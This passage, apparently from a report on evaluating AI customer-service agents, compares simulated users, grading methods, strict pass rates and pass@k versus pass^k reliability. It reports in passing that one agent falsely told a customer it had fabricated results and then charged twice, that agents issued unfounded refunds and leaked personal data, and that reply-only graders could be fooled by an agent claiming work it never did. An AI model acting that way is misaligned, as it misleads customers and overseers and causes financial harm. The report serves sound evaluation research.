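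The rate also depended on the agent, which is more worrying for a ranking. The language models flagged 0.4% of the replies to Qwen3.6-27B, 1.7% of those to Claude Opus 5 and 23.9% of those to GPT-5.2, although all three agents talked to the same simulated user under the same rules. No one checked these separate rates by hand, so some of the spread may come from the labelling. But the way an agent asks questions may well affect the quality of the simulated customer's replies.

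*Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) tested this by keeping the simulated user fixed and changing only how the assistant worded its replies. The simulated user completed 62.8% of workflows when the assistant reported only success or failure, and 92.8% when the assistant also repeated what it had just tried. In one example, the simulated user was supposed to try five car models for a taxi. It lost track and gave up after three when the replies were terse, but reached the fourth, which was available, when the assistant repeated each attempt. The difference largely disappeared once the simulated user kept a record of its own attempts.

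Incomplete notes also cause errors. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark at the payments company PayPal where the simulated user invented something in only 0.67% of runs. The rate rose steadily as they deleted facts from its note at random. They also tried ambiguous and confused customers, who themselves caused more failures. For the main results they chose a competent "power" user, so that a failure would usually be the agent's fault. The best argument for an unrealistically helpful customer is that it makes failures easier to interpret, even if it makes the pass rate a worse forecast of performance with real customers.

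### The same agent with a different simulated user

An agent's score can depend on which language model plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues ran GPT-4o on all 115 retail tasks in τ-bench with four different models as the customer. GPT-4o passed 67.0% of the tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Repeated runs varied by about three percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

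*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect from changing the model that plays the customer. Its 580 tasks cover ten areas, including airlines, shops and banks. Each customer has one of 22 emotions, such as annoyance, dread or relief, and a level of politeness, urgency and trust. A dissatisfied customer can leave, for instance after too many needless questions, and the attempt then fails. With GLM-5.2 as the customer, the best agent, GLM-5.3, passed all three attempts on 66.5% of tasks. With Qwen3-235B as the customer, GLM-5.3 did so on 31.7%, slightly less than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 32.2%.

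These figures show the effect of the model that played the customer, not of emotion, because both customers were emotional. Qwen3-235B may have left the conversation sooner or followed its instructions less well. GLM-5.3 may also have had an advantage when a model from its own family played the customer. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in ThinkingBox, where an OpenAI model plays the customer for several OpenAI agents.

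The choice of customer model doesn't always matter much. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), which extends AppWorld with a simulated user, GPT-5.5's scores had a standard deviation of only about two points across different customer models. A manual review found 4 wrong replies out of 312. The scores may vary so little because this user mostly answers the agent's questions, whereas a customer who can lose patience and leave has many more ways to affect the result.

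### Making the customer more lifelike

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini behave more like a human customer on 50 tasks by prompting it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But the model now expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and the average gap between simulated and human pass rates, across groups of tasks of similar difficulty, grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

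Other researchers base simulated users on real conversations. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o list the differences between ten real conversations and simulated versions of them, then used such traits to write a profile for each simulated user. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also bases customers on profiles from real conversations, and includes a test of how faithfully a model plays a user. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that a small model trained to play users scored 94.0 on that test, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5.

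A simulated user that sounds more human doesn't necessarily produce a more accurate pass rate. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) compared several methods for making simulated users more humanlike against real conversations, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time. The methods' ranking depended on the measure of quality, and for one model the plain simulated user, with no method added, came closest to that rate. Zhou and colleagues recommend running all the agents with simulated users, having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the ranking of the agents stays the same.

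## What counts as a pass

A finished run leaves behind the company's records, a log of the agent's tool calls and the messages the agent wrote. The main benchmarks differ in which of these they check, so an agent could make the same mistake in two benchmarks and fail only one.

### Four kinds of check

ThinkingBox compares all the records with a golden state, so even a change that nobody anticipated fails the attempt.

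EnterpriseOps-Gym instead uses database queries, each of which checks one fact about the final records. In one customer-service task, the agent has to link the right help article to a case about Windows Server 2022 and email the customer a proposed solution. Under the company's policy, an article found through automated search must be linked as "suggested", while "resolution" is for articles that proved useful after the case was resolved. One query counts the links between the case and the article that are labeled "suggested". Another counts the notifications about the case sent to the customer's email address. In the run that Malay and colleagues show, the agent chose the label "resolution" and never found the address, so it failed both checks.

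Queries let the expert ignore harmless differences, such as the wording of the email, but they only cover what the expert thought to check. An agent that also closed another customer's case by mistake would fail only if a query checked for that. Malay and colleagues had their annotators write queries for unwanted side effects as well as for the goal.

A third kind of check is based on the log of tool calls. It may require an action, such as a refund for a particular order, or forbid one, such as a transfer from a frozen account. Banerjee and colleagues use many of these checks in CRM-Agent-Bench. They count a required action only if the tool carried it out, but count a forbidden action even if the tool rejected the call.

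Finally, an LLM judge can mark rubric items. Mehta and colleagues give an example from CoreCraft that requires the reply to point out that a power supply is too weak for the graphics card. Their rubrics cover completeness, factual accuracy, compliance with the company's rules and use of the required format. The judge in CRM-Agent-Bench must also quote the passage that supports each verdict, and a program checks that the passage appears in the conversation.

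Most CRM-Agent-Bench tasks combine several kinds of check:

| Kind of check | Tasks that use it, out of 555 |
|---|---|
| Required actions | 529 |
| Details of those actions, such as the amount | 493 |
| Content of the reply | 402 |
| Expected final records | 180 |
| Order of actions | 164 |
| Forbidden actions | 107 |
| Records that must stay unchanged | 45 |
| Forbidden details, such as another customer's identifier | 31 |

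Only 200 of the 555 tasks have any check on the records. In the other 355, the grader relies on the log, the reply or both.

### CoreCraft's grader reads the reply

CoreCraft's container stores every change to the simulated company's records, but in the procedure that Mehta and colleagues describe, an LLM judge marks the agent's final response against a rubric. Each rubric item is supposed to be a fact grounded in the records. The judge doesn't compare the records after the run with a golden state.

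Surge AI's published accounts don't mention a separate check of the records. The closest is the account by Ritchie and colleagues, who count an attempt as successful if the agent gives the correct final answer or completes the action. An LLM judge with a rubric decides whether it did. Their environment logs everything the agent writes to the records, but they don't say whether the judge is given the log. Surge AI's launch post mentions only rubrics. Unless the judge is given more than these accounts describe, an agent could pass by saying it processed a return when it hadn't.

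This may not affect many tasks. In most of Surge AI's published examples, an employee wants an answer or a draft email, for instance about which motherboard sold best or whether a customer can still return a computer. Reading the reply is the natural way to grade these.

How much of the run a judge sees matters more for the mistakes that Surge AI found most alarming, which include agents issuing refunds without any basis and posting personal data in the wrong channels. An agent's reply needn't mention either, so a judge that saw only the final response could easily miss them. Surge AI presumably found them by reading the full runs.

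ThinkingBox has the opposite weakness. In the 477 tasks where it checks only the records, an agent could issue the correct refund, tell the customer the wrong amount and still pass.

### A checkout that went through twice

One run in CRM-Agent-Bench shows why the records are worth checking. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to complete a $15.50 PayPal purchase by processing the payment, sending a receipt, awarding loyalty points and logging the transaction, in that order. It also had to tell the customer that they had earned 155 points, and the customer's final points balance had to be 155.

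The agent did all of this correctly on its first turn. The simulated customer then pressed for timestamps and more identifiers, which the tools hadn't returned. In response, the agent wrongly claimed that it had made up its earlier result. On a later turn it ran the entire checkout again, which created a second transaction and awarded another 155 points.

| Check | What the grader found | Verdict |
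|---|---|---|
| Actions and their details | All four required calls succeeded | Pass |
| Order | The calls came in the required order | Pass |
| Reply | The agent told the customer about the 155 points | Pass |
| Final records | The balance was 310 points instead of 155 | Fail |

The action check evidently requires each call to happen at least once and allows repeats. The LLM judge accepted a true sentence about 155 points in the conversation. It should also have flagged a contradiction, because the agent had denied a result that its tools had returned. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge this as an error by their judge.

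The check on the records caught the second payment only indirectly, through the points balance. The task, as described, specifies the final balance but not the number of payments. If the agent had repeated the payment without awarding the points again, the balance would still have been 155 and the attempt would probably have passed, although the customer would have paid twice. Comparing all the records with a golden state would have revealed the extra payment in either case.

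Banerjee and colleagues also estimate that grading only the replies would have raised the pass rate by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points for four of the models they tested. Most of the difference came from the action check, which on its own ruled out a pass on 45 to 50 of the 555 tasks.

The gap is this large partly because the reply-only rate counts all 153 tasks without a reply check as passed. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, passed 371 of the 402 reply checks, or 92.3%. Adding the 153 automatic passes raises its reply-only rate to 94.4%, compared with 83.6% under the full rules. A benchmark designed to grade replies would have included reply checks for those 153 tasks too, and some attempts would have failed them. Grading only the replies would still overstate the pass rate, but probably by less than 11 points.

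Li and colleagues found a similar problem in ThinkingBox. Many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records, so neither a normal ending nor a successful tool call was good evidence that the agent had completed the task.

### Grading the result or the route

ThinkingBox and EnterpriseOps-Gym mainly grade the result. Malay and colleagues want agents to get credit for any valid route to the correct final state, and Li and colleagues removed tasks whose checks depended on the sequence of tool calls. One agent may find a customer by email address and another by order number. If both then refund the right order, it doesn't matter to the customer how the agent found them. Grading the result also keeps the test from depending on the habits of whoever wrote the reference solution.

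But some mistakes don't show up in the final records. An agent that looks up the wrong customer's account may see private information without changing anything. An agent might also transfer money without first validating the transfer, and the final balances will still be correct if the account happens to have sufficient funds. With a thousand customers, the same habit would eventually cause trouble. Because each task has only one customer, checking the agent's steps may be the only way to detect the risk. Banerjee and colleagues therefore require a valid process as well as a correct result, so an agent that takes a forbidden action fails even if it reaches the right final state.

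The drawback is that the grader may reject a sensible shortcut. In another CRM-Agent-Bench task, a customer asks to transfer $1,000 from an account that contains $180, then corrects the amount to $50. The agent has to call the validation tool once for each amount. In the run that Banerjee and colleagues describe, Gemini 3.1 Pro had already seen the $180 balance when it asked the tool to validate the $1,000 transfer. An agent that skipped this call and told the customer there wasn't enough money would presumably have failed, even if the final balances were correct.

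The two approaches overlap when only one tool can make a given change. If only the refund tool can issue refunds, requiring a successful call to it with the right details is almost the same as checking for the refund itself. Many of the 355 CRM-Agent-Bench tasks without a check on the records probably work this way. Requiring a particular lookup is different, because the agent might have found the same information elsewhere.

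This makes one of the benchmark's findings hard to interpret. Wrong or missing actions were the largest category of failure for every model, ranging from 54 tasks for the best model to 157 for Nemotron Super 3 120B. But when an attempt failed several checks, Banerjee and colleagues classified it under "action" first. We can't tell from the totals how often an agent got the wrong result and how often it reached the right one by a route the task didn't allow.

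The following table compares how the four graders, as their developers describe them, would treat some specific mistakes.

| Would the grader notice if the agent… | CoreCraft | ThinkingBox-Bench | EnterpriseOps-Gym | CRM-Agent-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reported a refund it never made? | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| made the refund but told the customer the wrong amount? | If the rubric covers the amount | In 30 tasks at most | No | If the task checks this part of the reply |
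| made the refund twice? | Only if the reply mentions it | Yes | If a query covers it | If a check on the records covers it |
| read another customer's data? | Only if the reply reveals it | No | No | If the task forbids it |

### All checks or nothing

All four benchmarks combine their checks in the same way. Each check *c* has the value 1 if the attempt meets it and 0 if not, and for a task with *m* checks the verdict is their product:

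*V* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₘ

An attempt passes only if it meets every check, because a single zero makes the product *V* zero. The strict pass rate is the average of *V* over all attempts. Checks that a task doesn't include don't affect *V*, so a task with only one check is easy to pass under the strict measure, even if much of what the agent did goes unchecked.

When an agent must meet every check to pass, its pass rate falls quickly as the number of checks grows. If it meets each of *m* independent checks with probability *p*, it passes with probability *p*ᵐ. An agent that meets each of twenty such checks 95% of the time therefore passes only about 36% of its attempts (0.95²⁰).

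Small improvements are magnified in the same way. If an agent passes each check 99% of the time instead of 95%, its pass rate on tasks with twenty independent checks rises from 36% to 82%. The pass rate on CoreCraft rose by about as much in 2026, from 30.8% to 80.5%. CoreCraft's tasks may have fewer checks, and those checks surely aren't independent, so the calculation doesn't explain the increase. But it shows that a pass rate can more than double without the agent becoming twice as good at each part of the work.

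### What the rates for single checks show

This calculation applies to EnterpriseOps-Gym only if its checks are independent and equally hard. The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 37.4% of the tasks, which had 5.3 checks on average. Under those assumptions, it would have met each check about 83% of the time, since 0.83 to the power of 5.3 is roughly 0.37, and its low pass rate would come from occasional slips.

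Malay and colleagues report a much lower actual figure in their appendix, where Claude Opus 4.5 met 67.7% of the individual checks and passed 37.0% of the tasks. If the checks were independent, meeting 67.7% of them would lead to a pass rate of only about 13%, roughly a third of the actual rate.

Malay and colleagues don't discuss this difference, but it probably arises because failed checks tend to occur together. An agent that opens the wrong customer's case may fail every check on the right one, and an agent that stops too early misses all the remaining steps. Tasks also differ in difficulty, so an agent may meet all the checks in an easy task and hardly any in a difficult one. Both patterns concentrate the failures in fewer attempts, so more attempts pass than if the failures were spread evenly.

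The varying number of checks also contributes. Some tasks have only two checks and one has 44. Suppose that half the tasks had two checks and half had nine, and that the agent met each check 67.7% of the time, independently. It would pass 46% of the short tasks and 3% of the long ones, for an average of about 24%. The average number of checks would be almost the same as in EnterpriseOps-Gym, but the pass rate would be nearly twice the 13% from the simple calculation.

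These figures also allow a rough estimate of how close the failed attempts came to passing. If all tasks had the same number of checks, the 37% of attempts that passed would account for 37 of the 67.7 percentage points. The remaining 30.7 points would have to come from the 63% that failed, so a failed attempt would have met about half of its checks on average. If the checks were independent and each had an 83% chance of being met, that average would be about 73%. Differences in the number of checks could shift the estimate, but it suggests that many failed attempts were not close to passing.

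The results for customer service show how much the choice of measure can matter:

| Model | Tasks passed | Checks met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 68.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.2% | 66.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7% | 55.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 7.1% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (Think) | 3.8% | 32.8% |

GPT-5 passed the most tasks but met fewer checks than either Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Opus 4.5, apparently because its failures were concentrated in fewer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed fewer than half as many tasks as GPT-5 but was only seven points behind on individual checks. Qwen3-4B met a third of the checks but almost never finished a customer-service task correctly.

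### The case for strictness

The alternative to a strict pass is partial credit, where an attempt's score is the share of checks it meets:

*r* = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₘ) / *m*

Suppose an agent finds the right order, calculates the right refund, closes the ticket and sends a polite message, but pays the money into another customer's account. If each of these five steps is checked separately, the agent scores 80%. But the customer hasn't received the refund, and the company now also has to recover the money from a stranger. Most people wouldn't call this work mostly right. Under a strict pass the agent fails, because the other four steps are worth nothing if the money goes to the wrong person.

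Malay and colleagues object to partial credit for a related reason. An agent can collect points for trivial parts of a task, such as the setup, while failing the main part. Checks for unwanted changes make this worse, because an agent that does nothing passes all of them. This may partly explain why Qwen3-4B passed a third of the checks in customer service.

Partial credit also depends on how finely the expert divides the work. In an EnterpriseOps-Gym task from human resources, the agent has to close an employee's case about access to a web portal and send the employee a survey. Three queries grade the attempt, and one requires both that the case is closed and that its pending approval has been granted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 created the survey but did neither, and it left one of the case's subtasks active, so it passed one query out of three. If the expert had written separate queries for the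 closure and the approval, the same run would have passed one out of four. Its partial credit would have dropped from 33% to 25%, and it would still have failed under strict scoring.

I think the most practical reason for strictness is missing from this list so far, namely supervision.

When an agent gets 90% of a task right, someone still has to find the other 10%. If nobody knows which part is wrong, that person has to check everything. For an agent working unsupervised, the useful number is how often its results need no correction.

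### Objections to strictness

A strict pass requires an agent to meet every check in a task, even though some checks matter more than others. In the customer-service task with the retired help article and the new support group, a Claude Sonnet model met four of the five checks but failed because it didn't change the case's status from "new" to "pending".

Setting the wrong status is a real mistake, because the policy was explicit and the case could end up in the wrong queue. But a colleague could correct it in seconds, which isn't true of a refund to the wrong account. The strict pass rate counts each error as one failure, the same as an attempt in which the agent did nothing.

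Format requirements raise the same problem more sharply. CoreCraft's rubrics can include format, and an attempt passes only if it satisfies the whole rubric. In one task, an employee asks for a bulleted list of customers affected by a product recall. If the rubric requires bullets, an agent that names all the right customers in a table fails, just like one that names the wrong customers. Format sometimes matters, for example when another program has to read the output. But Mehta and colleagues report only strict pass rates for CoreCraft, so readers can't tell how many attempts failed only because of format.

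Another objection is that test developers can make any agent look worse by adding checks, since an extra check can turn a pass into a failure but never the reverse. If each EnterpriseOps-Gym task had one more check, and Claude Opus 4.5 met it 95% of the time independently of the other checks, the model's pass rate would fall from 37.4% to 35.5% with no change in the agent. Readers therefore need the list of checks to interpret a strict pass rate.

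The number of checks doesn't explain every difference between benchmarks, though. CRM-Agent-Bench has 2,971 requirements across 555 tasks, or about 5.4 per task, almost the same as the 5.3 in EnterpriseOps-Gym. But the best pass rate on CRM-Agent-Bench is much higher, at 83.6%. The two counts aren't quite comparable, since CRM-Agent-Bench counts each step in a required order separately. Still, the gap in scores must come mostly from other differences, such as harder tasks in EnterpriseOps-Gym and newer models tested on CRM-Agent-Bench.

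These objections justify publishing more than the strict pass rate, but they don't make partial credit a better headline figure. A simple average also ignores importance, since it gives the bulleted list as much weight as the refund. It would be better to report separately how many failures involved a serious error, such as money sent to the wrong person, and how many a colleague could fix quickly. Experts would have to judge how serious it is to fail each check, and they wouldn't always agree, but a company deciding how closely to supervise an agent would learn much more from the result.

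Malay and colleagues sort their checks into three types. In customer service, the models met 70.0% of the checks on whether the records stayed consistent, 58.3% of those on whether the agent achieved the goal, and 45.5% of those on whether it followed permissions and procedures. A language model assigned the types from the experts' descriptions, so the boundaries between them are approximate. Still, the agents' failures in customer service can't have been mainly about inconsistent records.

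Mehta and colleagues give a model partial credit when they train it but require a strict pass when they test it.

### Strict scores in CRM-Agent-Bench

Banerjee and colleagues drew some of their tasks from five customer-management applications that they developed with practitioners, and adapted others from a public collection of example workflows for agents. Each task has a reference solution, which shows that it can be completed. Whenever the customer writes, the model first classifies the request, and the harness then gives the model only the tools for that kind of work. The scores therefore depend partly on how well the model classifies requests.

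The sixteen models passed between 64.3% and 83.6% of the tasks in the main run. The top eight were within three percentage points of one another, and three of them passed exactly 451 tasks. One run per task can't separate models this close together. Customer support was the hardest of the nine areas for every model:

| Model | All 555 tasks | 125 customer-support tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.6% | 63.2% |
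| Claude Opus 5 | 82.7% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 78.7% | 68.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 64.3% | 32.0% |

On average, the models passed 56.4% of the customer-support tasks, almost 21 percentage points less than in travel, the next hardest area. The overall score would mislead someone who wants an agent for a support desk, because Muse Glimmer 30B came twelfth overall but first in customer support, though it passed only three more tasks there than Claude Opus 5.

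Price was a poor guide to performance. Running Claude Opus 5 on all the tasks cost an estimated $191, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $16 and passed five more tasks.

Banerjee and colleagues also looked separately at 165 tasks in which the agent must avoid something, such as a forbidden action or a change to a protected record. All sixteen models together made 2,640 attempts at these tasks and avoided everything prohibited in 91.2% of them. But only 66.8% of the attempts passed in full, compared with 82.1% on tasks without prohibitions.

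Of the 876 failed attempts, 232 involved something the agent was told not to do. In the other 644, the agent had typically left out a required action, got a detail wrong or given an inadequate reply. If the benchmark had graded these tasks only on what agents must avoid, the agents would have looked far more capable of the work than they were.

An agent can also avoid a prohibited action without showing good judgment. It may never have reached the step where the action would come up, or the harness may not have offered it the forbidden tool at that moment. Nemotron Super 3 120B had the highest score on prohibitions, 95.2%, but completed only 59.4% of the same tasks. It also made the fewest tool calls of any model, about two per task, and fewer calls mean fewer chances to do something forbidden.

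## Success once and success every time

A strict pass describes a single attempt, and an agent's results vary between attempts. With one attempt per task, a score of 50% could come from an agent that always completes the same half of the tasks or from one that completes every task half of the time. A company would have to use these two agents very differently.

### Three ways to count passes

Benchmark developers use three measures for repeated attempts. Pass@1 is the average chance that a single attempt passes. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task passes, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* attempts pass, both averaged over tasks. Researchers already used pass@*k* for programming tasks. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^*k* with τ-bench in 2024 because a customer-service agent should handle the same request correctly for every customer who makes it.

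Suppose an agent makes *n* attempts at a task and passes *c* of them, and let C(*n*, *k*) be the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The estimates for that task are then

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The fraction for pass^*k* is the share of all possible sets of *k* attempts that contain only passes. The formula for pass@*k* subtracts the share that contain only failures from 1.

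Take an invented agent, A, that makes four attempts at each of three tasks:

| Task | Passes in 4 attempts | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade a membership | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Request a quiet room | 2 | 50% | 83% | 17% |
| Refund part of an order | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 50% | 61% | 39% |

The four attempts at the quiet-room task form six pairs. Both attempts pass in one pair, so pass^2 is 1/6. At least one attempt passes in five pairs, so pass@2 is 5/6.

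An agent B that passes each of the three tasks twice in four attempts also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@2 is 83% and its pass^2 is 17%. The difference grows with *k*. For four attempts, A has a pass@4 of 67% and a pass^4 of 33%, while B has 100% and 0%.

### Twenty attempts at each task

Li and colleagues ran 18 models twenty times on each of the 507 tasks in ThinkingBox-Bench, or 10,140 attempts per model.

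Here are the results for five of the models, with the tasks divided by how often the model passed them:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks never passed | Sometimes passed | Passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
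| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 31 | 408 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 54 | 415 | 38 |

If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance of passing each task, it would pass a given task twenty times in a row with probability 0.665²⁰, or about 0.03%. We'd expect that to happen on none of the 507 tasks, but it happened on 241. It would also almost never fail a task twenty times in a row, but it did on 106. Its chances must therefore differ greatly between tasks, like agent A's. Kimi-K3 is closer to agent B, since it passed 94% of the tasks at least once but only 13% every time.

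The pass^20 column needs a small correction because Li and colleagues calculate it as (*c*/20)²⁰, which gives a task with 19 passes a value of 36%. They chose this because the formula above gives zero for any task with fewer than *k* passes and so barely separates models on difficult tasks. Their formula raises Kimi-K3's figure from 13.4% (68 of 507 tasks passed all 20 times) to 17.6%. Claude Opus 5's 47.53% exactly equals the share of tasks it passed all 20 times, which would be odd under their formula unless it had almost no near misses. The counts in the last column are a fairer comparison than the published percentages.

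### Lack of ability and lack of consistency

Failures are most likely to reflect a lack of ability when a model never passes the task. About 62% of Claude Opus 5's failed attempts were on such tasks, compared with 14% of Kimi-K3's. Some of these tasks may be faulty, but most of the 106 that Claude Opus 5 failed on all twenty attempts can be done with the tools provided, unless the grader accepted wrong results. Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 of the 507 tasks at least once, so it must have passed at least 75 of those 106.

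Even so, twenty failures don't prove that the model lacks an underlying skill. It may misread one sentence of the policy the same way every time and, for example, always close a ticket that should stay open. A clearer instruction might fix this at once.

A model that passes a task only some of the time can evidently do the work under these conditions but lacks consistency. The main exception is a lucky pass. If a task comes down to granting or refusing a request, an agent that doesn't understand the policy may still sometimes choose correctly. A high pass@20 can therefore exaggerate a model's ability, especially if its pass@1 is low. Grok-4.3 passed 46% of the tasks at least once, but only 14% of its attempts succeeded, and it passed no task on every attempt.

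The groups are also approximate. A model with a 5% chance of passing a task will fail all twenty attempts 36% of the time, and one with a 95% chance will pass all twenty equally often. Some tasks in the "never" and "always" columns would move to the middle if the model made another hundred attempts.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 differ by about one percentage point in pass@1, so they would make about the same number of mistakes on 1,000 requests like these. But Claude Opus 5 passed far more tasks every time, so its mistakes fall on fewer tasks. If those tasks belong to kinds of request that a company can recognize in advance, the company can give those to people and leave the rest to the agent. This might be partly possible, since Claude Opus 5 passed 81% of attempts for the retailer but only 50% for the travel company. With GPT-5.4, there are fewer requests that a company could safely leave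 to the agent.

A model can raise its pass@1 by learning to do new tasks or by doing old ones more dependably. Mehta and colleagues saw mostly improved dependability when they trained GLM 4.6 on CoreCraft and tested it on Toolathlon, a separate set of 108 tasks with many kinds of software. Its pass@1 rose from 18.8% to 25.6%. The number of tasks it passed at least once in three runs grew from 32 to 38, while the number it passed in all three grew from 10 to 19.

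### Three rounds of CRM-Agent-Bench

Banerjee and colleagues ran all sixteen of their models on CRM-Agent-Bench three times. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 464 of the 555 tasks in the first round and 480 in each of the other two, for an average of 85.53%. It passed 434 tasks (78.20%) in all three rounds. If it had the same chance of passing every task, it would have passed only about 63% in all three, so here too some tasks were much harder for it than others.

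Gemini passed the same number of tasks in the second and third rounds, but the results of thirty tasks changed. Fifteen went from pass to fail and fifteen from fail to pass.

The extra rounds also help in judging the ranking. Gemini led Claude Opus 5 by only five tasks in the first round, fewer than the sixteen it gained in the next. But it came first in all three rounds, so its lead probably isn't due to chance. The order below it is less certain. Claude Opus 5 has the second-highest average, 83.29%, but ranks only sixth in the share of tasks passed every time, at 73.47%. The models ranked second to sixth on that measure are within two points of each other, so its lower rank there mostly reflects how close they are.

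Gemini's 78% and the 48% that Claude Opus 5 reached in ThinkingBox-Bench don't show that Gemini is more consistent, because the tasks and the number of attempts differ. A model with a 90% chance of passing a task on each attempt has a 73% chance of passing all three attempts (pass^3), but only a 12% chance of passing all 20 (pass^20). Developers choose different values of *k*, so a pass^*k* figure means little unless the value of *k* appears next to it. Yao and colleagues went up to eight attempts, and Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPMark*, used four for tasks in software such as Notion and GitHub.

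### When someone can repeat a failed attempt

Pass^*k* is a demanding standard when *k* is high. An agent with a 95% chance of handling each task correctly has a pass^20 of only 36%, as would a human employee with the same accuracy. Each customer's request is attempted once, though, so 95% of customers would get what they asked for.

pass^*k* is also too harsh when someone can notice a failed attempt and repeat it. Yao and colleagues give programming as the typical case, because automatic tests can reveal whether a piece of code works. If a developer can run the agent several times and keep the first version that passes the tests, pass@*k* is the more useful measure. By that standard, Kimi-K3 would be a better choice for ThinkingBox's tasks than Claude Opus 5, with 94% against 79% for up to twenty attempts, though twenty attempts also cost more than one.

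But a support desk has no golden state to compare the records with. It would have to recognize failures in some other way, and Li and colleagues' data suggest that this is hard. They examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models:

| What the failed attempts looked like | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent ended with a normal closing message | 85% |
| It had also made at least one call meant to change the records | 81% |
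| In addition, its last tool result showed no error | 67% |

A company that retried only the attempts with one of these visible signs would miss two-thirds of the failures. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, and the company retries once each failure it notices. The success rate rises to 75% if the company notices every failure, but only to 58% if it notices a third of them.

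Repeating an attempt can also do harm. In 43% of the failed attempts, the agent left behind a change it shouldn't have made. The benchmark deletes such changes before the next attempt, but a real company would first have to find and undo them. In CRM-Agent-Bench's PayPal example, the second checkout caused the failure.

Retries are most promising where a company can easily check the result and a mistake does little damage before the check. For instance, after an agent says it has added a guest's preference to a booking, a simple program could check whether the field is still empty. Draft replies are also well suited to retries, because an employee can read them before they are sent. Money transfers usually aren't, because the customer may receive the wrong amount before anyone checks.

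### Other parts of reliability

Passing repeatedly is only one part of what people mean by reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided the concept into four parts, with twelve measures in total:

- Consistency: does the agent get the same result, take similar steps and use similar resources when it repeats a task?
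- Robustness: does it still succeed when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone words the request differently?
- Predictability: does its stated confidence match how often it succeeds, and is it more confident when it has succeeded than when it has failed?
- Safety: how often does it break rules, and how serious are the consequences?

Their measure of consistent results keeps consistency apart from ability. For *T* tasks, with *p*ₜ as the share of attempts passed on task *t*, it is

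*C* = (1/*T*) × Σ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²

A task counts as 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and as 0 if it passes half the time. Agent A from the earlier example scores 2/3 and agent B scores 0, although both have a pass@1 of 50%. An agent that fails every task scores 1, so the measure is useless on its own for choosing an agent. But it can show whether models are becoming more consistent as they improve, which pass^*k* can't do because pass^*k* also rises with ability.

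Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. They used 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves browsing the web and working with files. They conclude that large gains in ability brought only small gains in reliability.

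Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, a customer support benchmark, but hardly at all on GAIA. The overall reliability score also penalizes agents for taking different steps or using different amounts of computing on each attempt, which most customers would never notice. But the finding doesn't depend only on those differences, because the models' results also varied considerably between attempts. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task.

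The results varied even though the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever they could. Small rounding differences, which depend on how busy the servers are, can still change a word and then everything after it, so a temperature of zero doesn't make an agent fully repeatable.

The opening request in ThinkingBox is always identical, so passing twenty times doesn't show that an agent would cope with twenty customers who word the same request differently. Rabanser and colleagues found that models often handled simulated tool failures well but differed widely in how sensitive they were to rewording.

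Predictability matters for retries. If an agent were reliably less confident when it had failed, a company could pass the cases the agent was unsure about to an employee. Recent models have generally become better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA.

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works unsupervised.

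### How far off a score could be

A benchmark contains a limited number of tasks, and another set made in the same way would give a somewhat different score. For *M* tasks with one attempt each, the standard error of a pass rate *p* is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *M* )

In about 95% of cases, the score will be within two standard errors of the rate the model would have over a very large number of such tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 66.5% on 507 tasks, so one standard error would be 2.1 percentage points.

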